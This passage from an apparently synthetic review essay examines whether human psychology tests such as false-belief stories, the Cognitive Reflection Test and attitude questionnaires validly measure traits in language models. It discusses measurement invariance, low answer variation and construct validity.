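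It is less clear whether the procedure counts as "theory of mind". The prompt stated that characters form beliefs only about things they do or observe, and that the answer should be "unknown" when a character has no belief. The task therefore didn't require Llama to infer that people learn by looking, which is roughly the inference that GPT-4 failed to make in the story about Anna's ice cream. No character in the example stories has a false belief, because each either knows what is in a container or doesn't. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a more varied set of stories that includes false beliefs.

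Earlier studies found similar position labels when models tracked ordinary objects and their properties. The lookbacks may therefore be a general way of tracking information that any reasoner would need to follow a false-belief story, rather than something specific to reasoning about minds.

The researchers also analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, 80 in each experiment. They had chosen models that scored above 80% on such stories, and many smaller models did much worse. The results therefore can't explain why a model fails when a container is transparent. The same method could explain this if researchers compared a story the model passes with an altered one it fails and found the layer at which the two runs diverge. No such analysis appears to have been published for a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026.

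### When a score means the same thing in two groups

Psychologists have a formal way to ask whether a test works alike in two groups, such as speakers of two languages. A test has measurement invariance if

*P*(response | ability, group) = *P*(response | ability).

This means that once we know a test taker's ability, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. The earlier example with invented pass rates breaks this rule. The children and models that lacked theory of mind had the same ability, but the children passed 10% of the time and the models 60%.

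Researchers usually test for invariance in stages, using a simple equation for each question:

score = starting level + weight × ability + error.

The first stage is to check that the same questions belong together in both groups, the second that the weights (the points each unit of ability adds) are equal, and the third that the starting levels (the scores at zero ability) are equal. Suppose each unit of ability adds 10 points in both groups, but people start at 40 and models start at 60 because a shortcut helps them. With two units of ability, a person will score 60 and a model 80. The test passes the first two stages but still shows a 20-point gap between takers of equal ability.

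*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) therefore requires the third stage, or its equivalent for rating-scale answers, before anyone compares average scores between people and models. Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds and Webb and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with undergraduates were made without such a test.

Results on the Cognitive Reflection Test suggest that measurement invariance between people and models would not hold for this test. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT solved every problem about prices but did slightly worse than people on the problems about workers. If both types of problem measured the same ability in the same way in people and models, a test-taker able to solve every price problem should also have beaten the average person on the worker problems.

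Comparing how far each group's score falls after a change to the task avoids part of the problem, because subtraction removes any constant advantage. This is one reason to trust the comparison of drops on the digit matrices more than that of raw scores. Comparing drops still assumes that losing a given number of points means the same thing for people and models.

### Validation needs differences between test takers

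Testing for invariance, like gathering most other evidence of validity, requires test takers who differ. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary anxiety test was informative because students with higher scores also seemed tenser to their friends. If every student had got the same score, the scores could not have correlated with the friends' impressions.

Park and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, and collected about 1,000 answers to each. They expected the answers to vary because they used the default temperature of 1.0. But in six of the studies, at least 99% of the answers to a central question were identical, which made the planned analysis impossible. One of these questions was whether to sacrifice one person to save five, on which people disagree. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect,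 because GPT-3.5 responded as though a matter of opinion had one right answer.

GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three of the eight studies that could be analysed. Many Labs 2, which tested people, had reproduced four of the same eight.

Low variation in answers can also make an effect look enormous. In one of the eight studies, people judge a giver more generous for a modest gift that is expensive for its kind than for a costlier gift that is cheap for its kind. Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. For people in Many Labs 2, *d* was 0.78, and for GPT-3.5 it was 9.25. A one-point difference in average rating would give a *d* of 0.78 if the standard deviation was 1.28 points, and 9.25 if it was 0.11. GPT-3.5's average ratings of the two givers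 may also have differed more than people's did, but a *d* of 9.25 doesn't mean that the effect was twelve times as strong as in people.

Researchers have tried several ways to create the missing variation. They can treat each model as one test taker, as Jung and colleagues did with 17 models, but this gives them a very small sample of systems that differ mainly in size, developer and training. They can tell one model to play many characters, but the results may depend on which characters they choose. Raising the temperature is the easiest method, but it adds mostly random variation, whereas differences between people are useful because they last. Someone who is anxious today, for example, will probably be fairly anxious next month.

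Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis, the standard method for finding which questions belong together, because nobody has established what a proper sample of language models would be.

### Checks on questionnaires and benchmarks

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a favourable result in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama models a questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon. Its 13 statements cover how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. Changing the temperature hardly varied the answers, so the researchers gave a randomly chosen statement a random rating from 1 to 7. The model then rated the other statements one by one, with all the earlier ratings in its prompt. They repeated this 500 times for each model and also surveyed 248 people.

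The models' ratings mostly met the usual criteria. Ratings of statements on the same topic were correlated, except in some of the older Llama model's answers, and ratings of usefulness and ease of use both predicted the intention to buy. The first two columns of figures in the table show how strongly each predicted it, on a scale where 0 means not at all.

| | Usefulness | Ease of use | Variation in intentions explained |
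|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 19.7% |

In Li and colleagues' study, ease of use was the most important factor in people's answers, but usefulness was the most important in every model's. A shop that used GPT-4o to decide what to improve would therefore get the priorities wrong. Li and colleagues still conclude that the models agree with people, on the grounds that all the relationships are positive and statistically significant.

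The method of creating variation is a more basic problem. If the first random rating is a 2, a model that stays consistent with it will also give low ratings to similar statements, and those ratings will correlate. Lin warns that this consistency comes from how models continue a text and isn't evidence of an underlying trait. The results suggest that the models recognised which statements were about the same topic, but they can't show that GPT-4o has purchase intentions.

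Jung and colleagues found the expected relationships too, including a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism scores across their models. With only 17 models, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to almost 0.8, so even this agreement with theory is uncertain. The more serious problem is that the questionnaires failed to predict biased behaviour. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to give more biased neighbourhood recommendations but score lower for racism. One possible reason is that an openly racist statement triggers the model's safety training, while a request for help moving house does not.

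Unreliable answers are another possible reason. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the statements about sexism. Inconsistency limits how well a score can predict anything:

highest possible correlation = √reliability.

A test with a reliability of 0.40, for example, can't be expected to correlate more than about 0.63 with anything else. But low reliability pulls correlations towards zero, so it doesn't explain why some were clearly negative.

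In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) looked for the abilities behind language models' benchmark scores. Psychologists infer such abilities in people from scores that rise and fall together. When researchers apply the same statistics to language models, the main "ability" they find is often just size, because larger models do better on almost everything. Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities, along with measurement error, influence scores. It described a large set of public benchmark results better than the psychologists' method did. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method from computer science that uses a few numbers summarizing a language model's known scores, instead of its size, to forecast performance.

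The finding about size applies to reasoning tasks too, and adds to the doubts about Kosinski's correlation between the two kinds of false-belief task. Showing that both kinds depend on a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, would require that, among models of similar size, they correlate more closely with each other than with unrelated tasks.

The questionnaire results apply less directly to cognitive tasks. A false-belief story or a bat-and-ball problem has a correct answer, so the score at least measures performance, even if its cause is unclear. A questionnaire item about sexism has no correct answer, and a model may have learned to give the acceptable one. Still, either kind of score may fail to predict behaviour elsewhere. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could keep track of characters' beliefs but struggled to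 choose actions that fitted them. A high score on questions about belief was therefore a poor guide to whether those models would use the information. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Mook's defence of artificial tests

Douglas Mook argued in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity* that a psychology experiment doesn't have to resemble life if its purpose is to test a theory. His argument may also apply to the demand that artificial tasks for language models be replaced with realistic ones.

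One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. A leading theory held that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harlow gave the monkeys a choice between a wire figure that supplied milk and a cloth figure that did not. The theory implied that they would prefer the wire figure, but they clung to the cloth one. Wild monkeys never meet either figure, but this doesn't weaken the result, because the theory's prediction was about the laboratory.

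Mook accepted that resemblance matters when researchers want to estimate how often something happens outside the laboratory. Jung and colleagues' objection therefore rules out using a questionnaire to predict which model will write biased letters, but it does not rule out artificial stories in general. A story about a person with a mislabelled bag of popcorn can be a good test of a theory about beliefs even if nobody ever meets such a person.

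Mook's defence does require a theory, and it is often unclear which theory a borrowed task tests in a language model. In children, the false-belief task tests claims about development, such as the claim that young children answer from their own knowledge because they can't yet represent someone else's mistaken belief. The Cognitive Reflection Test depends on a theory that people have an impulse to give one answer and sometimes override it. Neither theory was about systems that learn by predicting text. A model could score highly on false-belief stories because it has theory of mind or because it has learned that characters in such stories are wrong. A high score on the standard story can't distinguish between these explanations, however lifelike or artificial the story is.

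Some uses of these tasks do test a theory. Trott and colleagues used GPT-3 to test whether exposure to language could be enough to make a system sensitive to other people's beliefs. The design fits Mook's account because it tests whether something can happen at all, so GPT-3's answers were relevant even if it did not think like a child. Hu and colleagues suggest a more direct version, in which researchers train some models on text that includes words such as "know" and "believe" and others on text without them, then compare the models on false-belief stories. If those words help children learn about beliefs, models trained without them might do worse on the stories.

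A task can also test a theory about the model itself. If LLaMA2-70B expected an offence in every faux pas story, it should have reported one even when a character only asked for directions to the bar, and it did. Prakash and colleagues' hypothesis predicted the answer "beer" in a case where an ordinary understanding of the story would never produce it. These results are informative because they could easily have been different.

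### Using, adapting or replacing human tests

Li and colleagues think researchers can use human questionnaires on models largely as they are, provided they can make the answers vary. Kosinski takes a similar view of false-belief tasks, although he added controls.

Lin favours adapting human tests for models by keeping the role a construct plays in a theory and removing whatever assumes a human body or life. For example, conscientiousness in a person involves effort and self-discipline, but in a model it could mean following instructions carefully and organising answers well. Lin also wants the items reworded, because models may have read the published versions, and wants questions tied to observable choices instead of self-description.

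The adapted construct should also have a plain name. Calling a model's tendency to organise its answers "conscientiousness" may lead readers to assume that findings about conscientious people also apply to the model. Lin would use the human name only after showing that the measurements are equivalent. By that rule, most papers on these tasks would report "accuracy on false-belief stories" instead of "theory of mind".

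Jung and colleagues would replace attitude questionnaires with tests of behaviour in realistic settings, while still using psychological theory to choose which behaviours to include. Hu and colleagues want new tests built around a proposed computation. One of their examples is AGENT, a benchmark in which a model might first see characters save effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then be tested on scenes with a hole in a barrier. The model then has to apply the principle of saving effort to a scene it hasn't practised.

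The evidence favours replacing attitude questionnaires, since they didn't accurately predict behaviour. Adapting the human tests is more promising for reasoning tasks. Their basic design, in which one small change reverses the right answer, works on any test taker that can follow the story. The norms, such as the ages at which children pass, don't transfer.

Lin's main rule is that stronger claims need more evidence. Applied to a model's score on false-belief stories, it could work like this:

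| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model answers such stories correctly | New stories, and stable scores when the wording changes |
| The model works out what characters know | True-belief controls, varied reasons for knowing or not knowing, and success on other tasks that depend on belief |
| The model does as well as six-year-olds | The same stories given to children, and a test of measurement invariance |
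| The model reasons as people do | A specific account of how people reason, and experiments inside the model that confirm the same steps |

GPT-4's results on Kosinski's 16-prompt test support the first claim, at least for his 40 stories, and provide part of the evidence for the second. Its failures on stories with transparent containers count against the second claim in its general form. Testing the last claim requires experiments inside a model, which Prakash and colleagues have run, and an account of human reasoning to compare with the results, which psychologists have yet to settle on. Researchers could test the third claim by giving the same stories to children and a range of models, without a new theory or access to a model's inner workings.
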